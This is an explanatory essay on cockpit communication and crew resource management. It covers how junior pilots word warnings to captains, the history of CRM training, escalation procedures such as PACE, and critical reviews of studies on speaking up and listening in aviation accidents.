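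Because the experiment stated the aim, no first officer had to decide whether the rain was serious enough to mention or whether the captain had a good reason for his course. Captains and first officers also rated the incidents as similarly risky. A difference in their wording is therefore unlikely to reflect a difference in how sure they were.

About four-fifths of the answers asked the other pilot to act. The researchers sorted these into their six forms of request, and two people who independently coded a sample agreed 90 per cent of the time. Captains mostly used commands and first officers mostly used hints, and each group used its main form about three times as often as the other group did.

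Captains and first officers both became more direct as the danger increased. Commands rose from 47 to 63 per cent of captains' requests. Among first officers, statements of a shared obligation, such as "I think we need to deviate right about now", rose from 4 to 16 per cent. Fischer adds that the three most direct forms together rose from 24 to 47 per cent of first officers' requests. Even in the high-risk incidents, first officers still hinted more often than they used any other form.

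Most of the remaining answers were about something the writer would do himself. Captains announced the action in 91 per cent of these cases ("I'll call ATC"), while first officers asked permission in 57 per cent.

These results are better evidence than the three accidents that rank shapes wording. They do not show that the first officers were timid, since the decision was the captain's to make. Many of the hints were also clear. Fischer quotes "Clearance was to 9000!" and "I show you 15 kts [knots] slow", and a captain who accepted either statement would have little doubt about what to do.

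Politeness theory explained the pilots' wording less well than the difference in rank did. It predicts softer wording for more embarrassing mistakes, but pilots did not generally follow that pattern. In low-risk incidents, first officers were more direct about captains' serious mistakes. In high-risk incidents, they used more hints for the most embarrassing mistakes, the combination that should worry an airline most. This part of the analysis used only 107 of the 157 pilots, because the other 50 did not rate danger and embarrassment separately.

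The same experiment with 376 pilots from three European countries complicates the argument from national culture. Earlier surveys had found lower power distance among American crews than among European ones, so Fischer and Orasanu expected a larger difference between the ranks in Europe, but they found a smaller one. European captains hinted more than American captains, and European first officers gave more commands than American ones. In one of the three countries, first officers switched mainly to commands when the risk was high.

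Gender made little difference to how direct pilots were. Fischer and Orasanu compared 31 American women pilots with men of similar experience and found that in both groups captains mainly gave commands and first officers mainly hinted. The women gave reasons more often, in 64 per cent of their requests.

Writing an answer at a desk is much easier than interrupting a captain during an approach, so the experiment may overstate how often first officers would speak up. It also recorded only their first attempt, although the danger of a hint depends heavily on what the speaker does if the captain doesn't act on it. Some pilots might have followed an unanswered hint with a command, as the Air Florida first officer followed his question with a contradiction.

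### Which wording pilots would rather hear

Fischer and Orasanu next asked 63 pilots (31 captains and 32 first officers) to judge the different wordings. Each pilot imagined that he had just made the mistake in the incident and that the other pilot was correcting him. He then rated how well each wording would get him to do what the speaker wanted.

Captains rated obligation statements ("we need to"), preferences and hints from first officers above commands from them. First officers also preferred obligation statements to commands from captains. More direct forms did better in high-risk incidents, but both ranks still rated obligation statements above commands. Asking permission also got low ratings.

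Half of the pilots rated requests that came with a reason, which stated the problem or goal. They gave higher ratings than the pilots who saw requests without a reason, although they thought the requests no less direct. Fischer and Orasanu point out that a reason lets the hearer check whether the speaker has understood the situation correctly.

Captains approved of hints in the ratings, but soft proposals failed more often in the NASA transcripts. These results seem to conflict partly because the two studies measured different things. "Clearance was to 9000!" is a hint because it does not ask for an action, but it contains no softeners and would probably count as direct on the NASA scale. A first officer could follow both findings by stating the problem without softeners and then saying what the crew needs to do.

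The definition of effectiveness also favoured tact. Fischer and Orasanu defined an effective message as one that suited the problem "while maintaining a positive crew climate". According to Fischer, the lowest rating was for messages that were "tactless, excessive or inappropriate". A captain might therefore rate "Turn 30° right" poorly for rudeness, even though he would have obeyed it at once.

More importantly, the pilots knew they had made a mistake before they read the correction, and a hint works well on someone who already knows what it refers to. The KLM captain, however, was convinced that the runway was clear, and McBroom did not realise how few minutes of fuel he had. The experiment cannot show which wording would correct a mistaken belief like theirs, or get the attention of a captain who was too busy to listen properly.

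Pilots often did not use the forms they approved of. Captains especially liked obligation statements, yet these made up only 4 per cent of first officers' requests in low-risk incidents. In Fischer's comparison, captains' ratings matched the wording first officers chose only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.46, where 1 is a perfect match), and first officers' ratings matched captains' choices less well (0.30). Fischer and Orasanu suggest that crews find it hard to abandon familiar ways of addressing superiors and subordinates, and recommend training with specific examples.

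### Warnings that nobody speaks

Recordings and written answers cannot show how often a crew member notices a danger and says nothing. Bienefeld and Grote (2012), in *Silence That May Kill*, asked 1,751 airline crew members about occasions when they could have spoken up. Crew members reported staying silent on half of those occasions. First officers and pursers (the heads of the cabin crew) were silent most often, and captains least often.

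*Speaking Up?* (2017), an anonymous blog post, contains more detailed figures in tables copied from the survey. The figures are second-hand, but their overall average of 52 per cent for speaking up is in line with the published finding. On a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always), first officers averaged 31 and captains 87. Among first officers, 43 per cent said they had stayed silent for fear of damaging a relationship, and 33 per cent thought speaking would be futile. Far fewer first officers (23 per cent) than flight attendants (81 per cent) mentioned fear of punishment.

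The answers about relationships suggest deference, or at least a wish to avoid conflict in a small cockpit. The answers about futility have more to do with the listener. A first officer who expects the captain to ignore him has little reason to speak, and knowing a more direct phrase would not change that.

The survey is less informative about doubt. None of the ten reasons in *Speaking Up?* is simply being unsure whether there was a danger. The nearest is lack of experience, which 13 per cent of first officers gave. Yet Chute and Wiener (1996), in *Cockpit/Cabin Communication*, say that one reason flight attendants hesitate to warn pilots is that they doubt whether their information is accurate or important. People who were unsure may also have forgotten the occasion, especially if the flight landed safely, or may never have thought of it as a failure to speak up.

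Bienefeld and Grote's respondents all worked for one European airline and answered from memory, so the figure of one half may not hold elsewhere. It is also not a rate for accidents, where complete silence seems to be rare. In a later study of 172 accident recordings, crew members spoke up in all but two.

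## Crew resource management: how it arose and what it taught

Crew resource management (CRM) trains flight crews to use all the people and information available to them. It teaches junior crew members to challenge a captain and captains to respond well when challenged. Whipple calls the Portland crash a "watershed event" in CRM's history, and the NTSB's recommendation after the crash helped spread the training. But CRM also grew out of NASA research that focused more on crews' workload than on their politeness.

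### NASA's simulator and the 1979 workshop

For *A simulator study of the interaction of pilot workload with errors* (1979), H. P. Ruffell Smith had crews fly a full simulated airline trip at two levels of workload while he observed them and recorded their heart rates. On average, crews made more errors when they were busier, but some made far more than others. Crews with higher heart rates, a sign of stress, did not make more errors. Povenmire's bibliography for the US Air Force, *Cockpit Resource Management* (1989), traces the whole concept of CRM to this study.

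In 1979, NASA held a workshop for the airlines called Resource Management on the Flightdeck. According to Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, in *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (1999), speakers attributed the human errors behind most airline crashes to failures of communication, decision making and leadership. The workshop gave the training its original name, cockpit resource management, and many of the airlines left intending to develop courses.

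A few airlines had already started. In the late 1970s, KLM was teaching human factors based on Elwin Edwards's research. Sellards writes in *Cockpit Resource Management at USAir* that the airline's programme began in 1979 with a literature search and interviews with pilots.

In his paper for the workshop, the psychologist Robert Helmreich used Ruffell Smith's flights to argue that captains took on too much. In several flights, the captain took over the flying while also making the main decisions, and serious errors followed. Helmreich reasoned that it is most important not to overload the person making the decisions, because attention narrows under stress.

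Helmreich also described a reason for silence other than politeness or doubt. Under stress, members of a group depend more on their leader and may feel less responsible for the outcome. A first officer in this state has left the problem to the captain, perhaps without noticing, rather than held back a warning. Training him to speak bluntly would help only if it also taught him that watching for danger was still his job.

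### From management style to managing error

United Airlines launched the first comprehensive American programme in 1981. Its consultants modelled the course on the Managerial Grid, a form of management training devised by the psychologists Robert Blake and Jane Mouton. The grid has two scales from 1 to 9, one for a manager's concern for production and one for concern for people. A manager who gets results by giving orders scores high on the first scale and low on the second, and one who gives way to keep everybody happy does the opposite. Blake and Mouton recommended a high score on both.

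Pilots attended an intensive seminar and diagnosed their own management style. According to Helmreich and colleagues, courses of this period set out to correct authoritarian captains and unassertive juniors. The courses relied heavily on psychological tests and on games unrelated to flying. In one popular game, "Lost on the Moon", participants ranked supplies by how useful they would be for survival. Some airlines also had crews practise complete flights in a simulator, where mistakes did not count against them.

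Most pilots accepted the training, but some called it "charm school" or resented it as an attempt to manipulate their personalities. Their complaint was reasonable, because early courses recommended general ways of dealing with people without clearly defining what anyone should do in a cockpit. A flight engineer could finish a course knowing that he should be more assertive, but not knowing what to say when 5,000 lb of fuel remained.

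The emphasis on personality also simplified what had happened at Portland. Helmreich and colleagues say the NTSB blamed a captain who failed to accept his crew's input and an engineer who lacked assertiveness. But the agency had left open whether the junior crew members understood the danger at all.

By NASA's second workshop in 1986, a new kind of course was appearing, which Helmreich and colleagues call the second generation. Delta Air Lines' programme, which was typical, dealt with the crew as a team and covered briefings, stress and "situation awareness", meaning a crew's grasp of what is happening around them. The name changed from "cockpit resource management" to "crew resource management". Pilots liked these courses better, though some still complained of "psycho-babble" and objected to words such as "synergy".

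In the early 1990s, airlines extended the training to flight attendants, dispatchers and maintenance staff, and many taught pilots and cabin crew together. This made sense because a flight attendant may be the only person who can see smoke or ice. But Helmreich and colleagues suspected that broadening the courses to suit everyone had obscured their purpose, which was to prevent errors. When they asked crews what CRM was, a typical answer was "Training to make us work together better".

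Meanwhile, airlines were building CRM into ordinary flight training, and several added specific behaviours to their checklists. This fourth generation of CRM depended less on personality, because pilots can follow a checklist item whatever their management style.

Helmreich and colleagues promoted a fifth generation of crew resource management, based on the idea that even good pilots inevitably make errors. Crews would try first to avoid an error, then to catch it before it took effect, and finally to limit the damage. Suppose a pilot is about to enter a wrong position in the flight computer that would take the aircraft into a hill. A careful briefing might prevent the mistake. If it doesn't, the other pilot can catch it by checking the entry before the computer acts on it. As a last resort, the other pilot can notice that the aircraft is off course and say so in time.

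This approach could also make warnings easier to give. If an airline tells its captains that they will make errors on most flights and expects the crew to catch them, a correction threatens the captains' standing less. Helmreich and colleagues add that the airline must not punish honest errors, though it may punish deliberate violations. They had no results for the fifth generation when they wrote.

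### When the training became compulsory

American regulators began with advice. In a 1979 bulletin, the FAA told its inspectors to encourage the training, and in 1989 it issued an advisory circular on how to provide it. Kaps (1999), in *Crew Resource Management*, quotes the FAA's 1995 statement that its aim was to prevent accidents "through better crew coordination".

In 1990, the FAA introduced a voluntary training system for airlines called the Advanced Qualification Program. An airline that joined could design training to suit its needs, but had to give all its flight crews CRM courses and practice on complete simulated flights, and test them in the simulator. Most large American airlines were moving to the new system by 1999.

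The FAA issued a general requirement for CRM training in December 1995. From March 1998, nearly 19 years after the NTSB's recommendation, airlines could not use pilots or flight engineers who had not completed approved CRM training. The same applied to flight attendants and dispatchers a year later. Many smaller charter and air taxi operators had until March 2013 to train their crews.

### Briefings, callouts and unanswered challenges

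Captains can invite correction when they brief the crew before a flight or an approach. "Speak up if you see anything" helps, but it leaves the first officer to decide what is worth mentioning and how to say it. A captain might instead say, "If I go below 1,500 feet before the marker, tell me. If I don't correct it, tell me again." This mainly affects the captain, who would look foolish if he resented a warning he had asked for in front of the crew. It also makes speaking up less risky for the first officer, who is now doing as he was asked.

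With standard callouts, the airline chooses the words and the limits beforehand. During an approach, the pilot who is not flying watches the instruments and says "speed" or "sink rate" when a reading passes its limit. The Flight Safety Foundation's widely used guidelines set a normal maximum descent rate of 1,000 feet a minute. Under the same guidelines, crews approaching in cloud must abandon the landing if the aircraft is not stable by 1,000 feet above the airport.

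A callout leaves the first officer almost no words to choose, so he has little chance to soften them. It also removes much of his doubt, because he only has to judge whether the needle has passed the mark, not whether the captain is making a mistake or has a good reason for descending quickly. But callouts only work for dangers that somebody has foreseen and set a limit for.

Warnings about low fuel are unclear when there is no agreed limit. When the NTSB was pressing the FAA to make airlines publish minimum fuel figures, it reported that pilots of the same aircraft type "varied widely" in their estimates of the fuel needed for an approach and a second attempt, according to the FAA's record of the correspondence. If pilots disagree that much, "low on fuel" can mean a comfortable margin to one and an emergency to another, even when said firmly.

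Airlines also adopted a procedure for when a pilot's challenge gets no answer, partly because a pilot can be incapacitated without slumping over the controls. In a common version, a pilot who gets no reply to two spoken challenges must assume that the other pilot is incapacitated and take control. If the aircraft has already deviated significantly from its proper path, one unanswered challenge is enough.

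The rule helps a first officer who can't tell whether the captain is ill, busy or ignoring him, because it prescribes the same response in each case. It also gives the captain a strong reason to reply. But it applies only to silence, and both the KLM captain and McBroom answered, the first with "Oh, yes" and the second with "Okay". To cover such cases, the rule would have to require an adequate answer, and crew members would need a way to judge whether an answer was adequate.

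### The escalation ladder and the Portland fuel warning

In the 1990s Robert Besco, a retired American Airlines captain, promoted PACE (probe, alert, challenge and emergency action), a sequence of steps for a crew member who has received an inadequate answer. The crew member first asks a question to understand the situation better. He then tells the captain what is wrong and, if nothing changes, challenges the plan itself. The last step is to act, or to demand immediate action, because the danger is imminent.

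The ladder mainly changes how the speaker behaves. He can start with a tentative question, without being blunt or certain, as long as he says something more definite if the answer doesn't settle the matter. This is a more useful lesson than a general instruction to be assertive.

United 173's flight engineer, Forrest Mendenhall, could have used it at 17:50, when McBroom proposed staying in the air for about 15 more minutes. Mendenhall told him this would "really run us low on fuel". The plane had about 5,000 lb of fuel left, enough for about 22 minutes.

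Suppose the approach would have taken ten minutes and the crew wanted five minutes' fuel left on landing. They would have had to start the approach within seven minutes, by 17:57. Mendenhall's warnings might then have gone as follows.

| Step | Time | What Mendenhall could have said | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 17:50 | "We've got five thousand pounds. How many minutes do you make that?" | A fact, and a reason to turn pounds into time |
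| Alert | 17:51 | "I make it about 21 minutes. We can't hold for 15 of them." | The conflict with the captain's plan |
| Challenge | 17:52 | "Captain, we have 20 minutes' fuel. We need to start the approach by 17:57, whether or not the cabin is ready. Do you agree?" | A time limit, a proposed action and a demand for an answer |
| Emergency action | 17:57 | "We're out of time. Turn for the runway now, and tell approach we have to land." | An instruction to the first officer, who was flying |

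Above all, Mendenhall's real warning lacked the challenge. In Goguen and colleagues' terms, the challenge is a draft order, so McBroom would have had to accept or reject it. He could say "Okay" to a fuel reading without changing anything, but answering "Okay" to "Do you agree?" would have committed him to a time. Just after 17:57, he actually said he would like to land in another ten minutes and sent Mendenhall to check on the cabin. If he had already agreed to start the approach by then, everyone in the cockpit would have noticed the contradiction.

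The ladder would also have helped if Mendenhall was unsure how serious the situation was, as his later surprise suggests. He could honestly have asked the first question without having done the sum, and any of the three men could have answered it. The five-minute allowance would have roughly covered one step of the coarse total fuel gauge. But if nobody had done the sum, he would have had no time limit to give when he reached the challenge.

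Emergency action would have been much harder for the flight engineer. He had no flying controls, so he would have needed the first officer, Beebe, to turn the aircraft against the wishes of the captain, McBroom, who could have ordered Beebe to turn back. A crew is unlikely to improvise this well, so the airline would have needed to tell all three men beforehand when a junior crew member could act and how the captain should respond.

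At Tenerife, the engineer's question was a probe, but he had too little time to work through the other three steps. A crew member who hears something alarming during take-off has to start near the top of the ladder, by saying "Stop". Training the engineer to follow the steps in a fixed order would therefore have made things worse for him.

### Whether challenge weakens command

Teaching junior crew members to object, and sometimes to take over, raised worries about the captain's authority. A crew that debates every decision may be slow in an emergency, and a first officer who takes control may be wrong. Helmreich had evidence of the problem from the beginning, because junior members of several of Ruffell Smith's simulated crews tried to take over the captain's responsibilities. He also thought that a democratic captain, popular on routine flights, might find it harder to take charge in a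 crisis, when an authoritarian one might do well.

The designers of the early courses replied that a captain could be both open and firm. Helmreich expected captains who cared about both the task and the people around them to get the best results in a crisis. Blake and Mouton's recommendation was similar: leaders should score high on both scales. By that standard, a captain who gave way to keep the peace was failing too. United put "command" first in the name of its course, Command, Leadership and Resource Management, and some airlines later added leadership training for new captains.

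Helmreich's argument about workload supports the same reply. A captain who gives the flying to the first officer has more attention for the decisions that only he can make, so delegating can strengthen his command. McBroom had handed over the flying at Portland, but he had not assigned anyone to watch the fuel.

The reply works well for probing, alerting and challenging, which leave the decision with the captain and give him better information. It works less well for emergency action, which may take the decision away from him. Specific limits make this easier to accept than a general right to intervene. If the first officer will take control only after two unanswered challenges, the captain knows he can keep his command by answering. He has no such assurance if the first officer may intervene whenever he feels uneasy.

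## How well crew resource management worked

Most pilots approved of CRM courses. After taking one, they generally gave better answers about teamwork and behaved better in front of an observer, but nobody has clearly shown that the courses reduced accidents.

Evaluators usually follow a scheme by the American researcher Donald Kirkpatrick, who separated four kinds of result. For CRM they are:

- reactions: whether pilots liked the course and thought it useful;
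- learning: what they knew afterwards, and whether their attitudes had changed;
- behaviour: what they did in a simulator or on a real flight;
- organisational impact: whether the airline had fewer accidents.

Success on one of these does not guarantee success on the others. A first officer may enjoy the course and learn that he should challenge a captain twice, but still say nothing when a real captain flies too low.

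### Opinions, knowledge and behaviour

In 2001, Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts of CRM training in aviation. Trainees generally liked it, learned from it and changed their behaviour, but the reviewers could not tell whether flying had become safer. *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006) followed up with 28 accounts from aviation, medicine, offshore oil and other fields. By then United's course was 25 years old and other industries were copying the idea, but the review still described CRM's true impact as undetermined.

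*Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) is a meta-analysis of 16 evaluations. Trainees rated the courses at about 4 out of 5. The training had large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. By the usual convention, a large effect is about 0.8 standard deviations, so the average trained pilot would score higher than roughly 79 per cent of untrained ones. For a medium effect of 0.5, the figure is about 69 per cent.

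The result for attitudes is the easiest to discount, because people who have just spent two days hearing that juniors should question captains know which answer is expected. Behaviour is better evidence, but crews in a simulator know they are being watched, and annoying the captain there has few consequences. Ratings of CRM behaviour can also cover briefings and the sharing of work, so a large overall effect does not mean that first officers became much more willing to challenge a captain.

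*An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme* (O'Connor, Jones and colleagues, 2012) found that US naval aviators thought CRM training useful, knew its concepts and had positive attitudes towards them. But it found no good evidence that the training affected the rate of CRM-related mishaps, the navy's word for accidents, from 1997 to 2007.

### Why accident rates cannot settle the question

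Accidents are too rare for a modest improvement to stand out, so the naval result does not prove that the training failed. Suppose an airline would average ten crew-related accidents in a given period without CRM, and the training prevents two. A count that averages ten varies by about three in either direction by chance (the square root of ten is 3.2). If the airline had eight accidents, its managers could not tell whether the training or chance explained the drop.

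Combining accident figures from many airlines over many years reduces the role of chance, but other things changed in that time. Airliners gained better alarms for high ground, other aircraft and sudden changes of wind. Engines became more reliable, and simulators let crews practise more emergencies. New aircraft no longer needed flight engineers, which changed who was in the cockpit to give a warning. If CRM worked, accidents should have fallen, but these other changes could have caused a fall without it.

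There has hardly been a good comparison group for judging how well CRM worked. The airlines that adopted it early did so by choice and probably differed from the rest in other ways. After March 1998, American airlines could not use pilots who lacked CRM training.

Investigators can instead examine accidents for the failures that CRM was meant to prevent. In *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), the NTSB examined 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 and found inadequate monitoring or challenging in 31 of them, or 84 per cent. This is weaker evidence for teaching first officers to speak up than it seems, because the category combines a first officer who sees that the aircraft is too low and keeps quiet with one who never looks at the altimeter. In 1995, an airliner hit trees on its final approach near Hartford, Connecticut. The first officer had not seen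 the problem, so he had no warning to soften, and the NTSB wrote that he would have been better able to notice the height and call it out if he had been monitoring the instruments.

The way the NTSB chose its accidents also pushes the figure up. The study covered crashes in which the crew's errors played a part, so in each case the crew had not corrected an error in time. Investigators looking back will usually find a moment when somebody could have caught it. To know how often monitoring fails, they would also need data on flights where a colleague caught the error.

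The GAO, which investigates for the US Congress, looked at a wider set of 169 accidents involving the ten largest American airlines from 1983 to 1995. It judged that the pilots' performance had partly caused about 30 per cent of them. In at least a third of those, the pilots had not used CRM principles correctly. That is about 15 accidents, or 9 per cent of the 169, including a 1994 crash at Charlotte, North Carolina, which killed 37 people. Most of the difference from the NTSB's 84 per cent arises because the GAO included more kinds of accident. But the GAO's share is much smaller even among accidents that pilots helped to cause, so the GAO probably applied a narrower test.

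### What crews said in 172 accidents

Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, studied what crews said before crashes. They collected 372 transcripts from three online databases and kept 172 after removing duplicates, unusable files and those not in English. The accidents involved airlines from 42 countries, took place between 1962 and 2018, and killed 11,001 people. The researchers roughly estimated that this was 15 per cent of all deaths in commercial and corporate aviation over that time.

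The analysis used 14,128 conversational turns, a turn being everything one person says before someone else speaks. Captains spoke 6,725 of them, and first officers and flight engineers spoke the other 7,403. Research assistants marked a turn as safety voice if the speaker raised a possible danger or expressed concern, but did not count routine checklist items. They then scored how the others responded over the next three turns: −1 for contradicting the warning, 0 for ignoring it, 1 for agreeing aloud, and 2 for acting at once.

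Someone spoke up in all but two of the accidents. One exception was Air India 182, which was destroyed by a bomb, so the silence there is not evidence of deference. The other was TAM 3054, a Brazilian flight. On average, about 14 per cent of the turns in a transcript were safety voice. The researchers conclude that we cannot assume accidents happen because people fail to speak up, and that speaking up is not enough to prevent an accident.

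The second conclusion is sound, but the first depends on a low threshold for what counts as speaking up. Before TWA 514 hit a mountain in 1974, the first officer said, "I hate the altitude jumping around", and later that watching it gave one a headache. Both remarks count as safety voice in the study, though a captain could easily have taken them as complaints about a faulty needle. The coding does not distinguish such hints from a direct instruction like "Climb now", so the study cannot test whether softer warnings failed more often.

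The paper also counts warnings that came too late. It illustrates the best kind of response with United 173, where the first officer said "We can't make anything" and the captain told him to declare a mayday. The engines were already failing. A transcript containing only that exchange would still count as one in which the crew spoke up and the captain acted at once.

In the transcript study, captains' own remarks about danger also count, so "someone spoke up" does not mean that a junior did. This partly explains why the result differs so much from the airline survey by Bienefeld and Grote, whose respondents recalled keeping silent on half of the occasions when they could have spoken. The survey asked about individual occasions, whereas in the transcript study a single remark by anyone is enough for a whole flight. A first officer could say nothing about three dangers and mention the fourth,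 and the flight would still count as one where someone spoke up.

The responses were better than the usual accounts of arrogant captains suggest. In 82 of the accidents, nearly half, the researchers found only effective listening. In 33 accidents they found repeated poor responses, with as many as 33 on one flight. Good listening often could not save the aircraft. On Scandinavian Airlines 751, the first officer reported engine trouble several times and the crew recognised the problem, but the engines had taken in ice from the wings and nobody could repair them. On a US Air Force flight, the co-pilot said there were a lot of birds and the captain agreed, but it was too late to avoid them, and 24 people died.

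Like the eight NASA transcripts, the 172 leave out flights where a warning worked and nothing went wrong, so they cannot show how often speaking up prevents an accident. They probably make it look less useful than it is.

The coding is reasonably reliable but not precise. On two transcripts totalling 291 turns, agreement between coders was 0.62 after correcting for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. Nobody checked agreement on the other 170 transcripts.

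### Before and after 1981

CRM was supposed to increase speaking up, but in these transcripts the share of safety voice fell over the years. Noort and colleagues took 1981 as the start of CRM and found less safety voice after it than before. They also found that listening improved, and suggest the two are connected, since a first officer whose captain responds the first time does not need to repeat a warning. They add that CRM may have prevented accidents, in which case the flights where it worked best would be missing from the data.

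Both ideas are plausible, but the transcripts also became longer. According to Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie's *Safety Listening in High‐Risk Situations* (2025), recorders from the 1960s onward typically kept the last 30 minutes of sound, while those from the early 2000s kept two hours. They list the length of each recording in a smaller sample, drawn partly from the same collection. The five cockpit transcripts from 1967 to 1977 cover between 1 and 13 minutes, and most of those from 2009 onwards cover more than an hour and a half. A longer transcript contains more ordinary talk from before anything went wrong, which lowers the share of safety voice even if the crew raise every danger. Asiana 214, which crashed in 2013, has a 125-minute recording and the lowest share of any flight where someone spoke up, at 1.13 per cent.

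Another weakness is the choice of 1981 as the dividing line. United started CRM that year, but as Noort and colleagues acknowledge, airlines did not all introduce it at once. Many crews flew for another decade or more without any CRM training, so a split at 1981 compares one era with another. A steady yearly decline explains 25.2 per cent of the variation in safety voice and the split explains 25.3 per cent, so the figures are no particular reason to think that anything happened in 1981.

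A more basic problem with the evidence on listening is that some of the printed statistics are inconsistent. The study relies heavily on F tests. The F value compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and the two numbers in brackets, the degrees of freedom, reflect how many groups and observations there were. These three numbers determine the p-value, so a reader can check it.

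| Finding | Printed result | p-value that fits the printed F |
|---|---|---|
| Safety voice declined over the years | F(1, 166) = 55.8, p < 0.001 | Below 0.001 |
| Others listened less to junior crew than to captains | F(1, 229) = 1.345, p = 0.002 | About 0.25 |
| Listening improved after CRM | F(1, 133) = 1.685, p < 0.001 | About 0.20 |
| Listening improved over time at airlines from low power distance countries | F(22, 829) = 2.057, p = 0.003 | About 0.003 |

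As printed, neither the result for junior crew nor the overall improvement in listening is statistically significant. The most likely explanation is a misprint. If 229 and 133 belong in the first position, with roughly 860 and 950 in the second, both p-values and the printed effect sizes are correct, and the totals match the 1,090 responses the researchers coded. But a test with 229 in the first position compares about 230 groups, not two ranks. It could show that listening varied a great deal without showing that juniors were listened to less. The paper gives no average score for either rank.

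Juniors may well have been listened to less, as most people in aviation would expect, but this study is weak evidence for it. The evidence that listening improved is stronger for airlines from low power distance countries, where the printed figures are consistent.

Noort and colleagues also conclude that poor listening discouraged crews from speaking up again. The relationship is small, accounting for about 4 per cent of the variation in safety voice, and its direction is unclear. The printed coefficient is negative, which would link better listening with less safety voice on a scale where higher scores mean better listening. The coefficient supports the researchers' conclusion only if they reversed the scale for this test, which they do not mention. They also compared averages for whole transcripts, so the result cannot show that a captain's poor response came before the junior's silence.

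### Power distance in the transcripts

Gladwell had argued from a few crashes that national culture silences junior pilots. Noort and colleagues used the transcripts to test this claim, giving each airline the power distance score on Hofstede's index of the country where it was registered. The scores averaged 49 and ranged from 11 to 104.

Power distance had no effect on safety voice when the ranks were taken together in a simple linear test. The effect appeared when the researchers separated them. First officers and engineers spoke up more at airlines from low power distance countries, while captains spoke up more at airlines from high ones. For juniors, each extra point on the index multiplied the odds that a turn was safety voice by 0.992. Over 50 points this becomes:

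0.992⁵⁰ = 0.67

The odds are therefore about a third lower. If 14 per cent of a junior's turns were safety voice at the lower score, about 10 per cent would be at the higher one. Hofstede scored the United States at 40 and Colombia at 67. Over that 27-point gap, the estimate falls from 14 per cent to a little under 12. This supports Gladwell's general claim that juniors from higher-scoring countries speak up less, but a difference that small would be hard to notice in a single cockpit.

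A second analysis, which pools the ranks and fits a curve, is harder to interpret. Putting scores into the published equation gives a safety voice share of about 6 per cent at a power distance of 11, 17 per cent at 40, 11 per cent at 70 and nearly 40 per cent at 100. Few airlines can have been near either end of the scale, so the estimates there are not very reliable. The middle of the curve falls, as Gladwell would predict, but the curve as a whole hardly shows a steady effect of hierarchy. The paper also misprints the p-value as below 0.001. The F value corresponds to about 0.03, which is still significant but much weaker evidence.

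Power distance had almost no correlation with how others responded to juniors (r = −0.04), and listening did not account for its effect on whether juniors spoke up. The researchers had expected high power distance to keep juniors quiet by making captains listen badly. If these findings are right, a junior in a strongly hierarchical culture may hold back because of what he expects to happen, even when his own captain would have listened. Training captains to respond well would then do little unless they also told juniors beforehand, for example in the briefing, that they would listen.

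The changes over time occurred mainly at airlines from low power distance countries, where safety voice fell most and listening improved. Noort and colleagues infer that CRM worked less well elsewhere and needs adapting to more hierarchical cultures. That may be true, since Americans designed the early courses for American crews. But American airlines also adopted CRM first, and over half of the transcripts involve American aircraft or airspace. A cut-off of 1981 suits American airlines far better than an airline that began training its crews in the 1990s. The weaker result elsewhere could simply be because the cut-off was too early for those airlines.

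A country's score is also a crude measure of a crew, because many airlines employ foreigners and Noort and colleagues could not find out individual pilots' nationalities. They argue that such errors would tend to hide a real effect. Random errors often do, but a country's score is also related to its wealth, its regulators and the age of its aircraft, any of which could affect what happens in an emergency.

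### How people respond to a warning

One problem with a single score for listening is that a captain who checks a warning and correctly rejects it scores lower than one who ignores it. Pandolfo and colleagues looked more closely at how listeners responded in 45 incidents: 15 fatal crashes, 15 with damage but no deaths, and 15 with neither. They found 172 acts of safety voice, including warnings by air traffic controllers, and sorted the responses into six kinds.

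| Response | What the listener does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Implementing | Acts on the warning | Virgin Australia 669 (2019): a controller tells a crew taking off from the wrong runway to stop, and they do |
| Declining | Considers the request and refuses it | US Airways 1549 (2009): offered a runway, the captain answers "Unable" and lands on the Hudson River |
| Questioning | Asks what the speaker said or meant | Delta 191 (1985): the first officer mentions lightning, and the captain asks "What?" |
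| Elaborating | Adds information or helps to interpret the problem | UPS 1307 (2006): the crew discuss a smell of burning and work out that the cargo is smoking |
| Dismissing | Rejects or passes over the warning without considering it | Kalitta 808 (1993): warned of a stall, the captain says "I got it, back off" |
| Token listening | Agrees aloud but does not follow through | A South African DC-4 (1962): the crew say they are descending to 3,500 feet, then collide with another aircraft at 4,000 |

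The first four count as engaging with the warning, even without agreement. This is the main advance on the earlier scoring, and it also allows for warnings that are wrong. In 2001, a Japanese controller trying to separate two airliners told the wrong one, Japan Air Lines 907, to descend while its own collision alarm was telling the crew to climb. The crew obeyed the controller and narrowly missed the other aircraft, but a score that treated obedience as good listening would have rated them perfectly.

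Listeners rarely dismissed a concern openly. More often they gave a reasonable answer to only part of it. In 2017, the crew of Air Canada 759, approaching San Francisco at night, mistakenly lined up to land on a taxiway where four airliners were waiting. They told the controller that they saw lights on the runway and asked him to confirm that they could land. The controller correctly replied that the runway was clear but did not ask about the lights. The crew accepted this and continued. A pilot on the ground then called out, "Where's this guy going? He's on the taxiway!", and the controller ordered the flight to climb away.

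The Air Canada crew worded their question softly, but they were probably also unsure, and blunter wording would not have told them which surface they were looking at. They needed someone to take the lights seriously. The exchange resembles the one at Tenerife, where a confident answer to a doubtful question also settled the matter too soon. At San Francisco there was more time, and a third person could see the danger.

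A soft suggestion succeeded on Trans-Air Service 671, a cargo flight that lost engines over France in 1992. The first officer asked whether they could land at a military airfield. The captain refused, saying the runway was too short. Instead of arguing, the first officer asked the controller how long it was, and the controller said 4,000 metres. "Oh yeah, OK", said the captain, and they landed there safely. The first officer's suggestion was no more forceful than the KLM engineer's, but he checked the captain's objection with the controller.

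Persistence helped in other cases. In 1999, the crew of United 1448 got lost in fog after landing and ended up on a runway. They reported their position repeatedly, while the controller told them to stand by and cleared other aircraft to take off. One passed close over them. The next crew in line, from US Airways, refused to move until someone had located the United plane. Pandolfo and colleagues call it "amplifying" when a third party takes up a warning, and "escalating" when the original speaker repeats it more urgently. CRM courses have mostly taught escalation, but a warning may be easier to believe when a second speaker backs it, because this suggests that the first was not simply confused.

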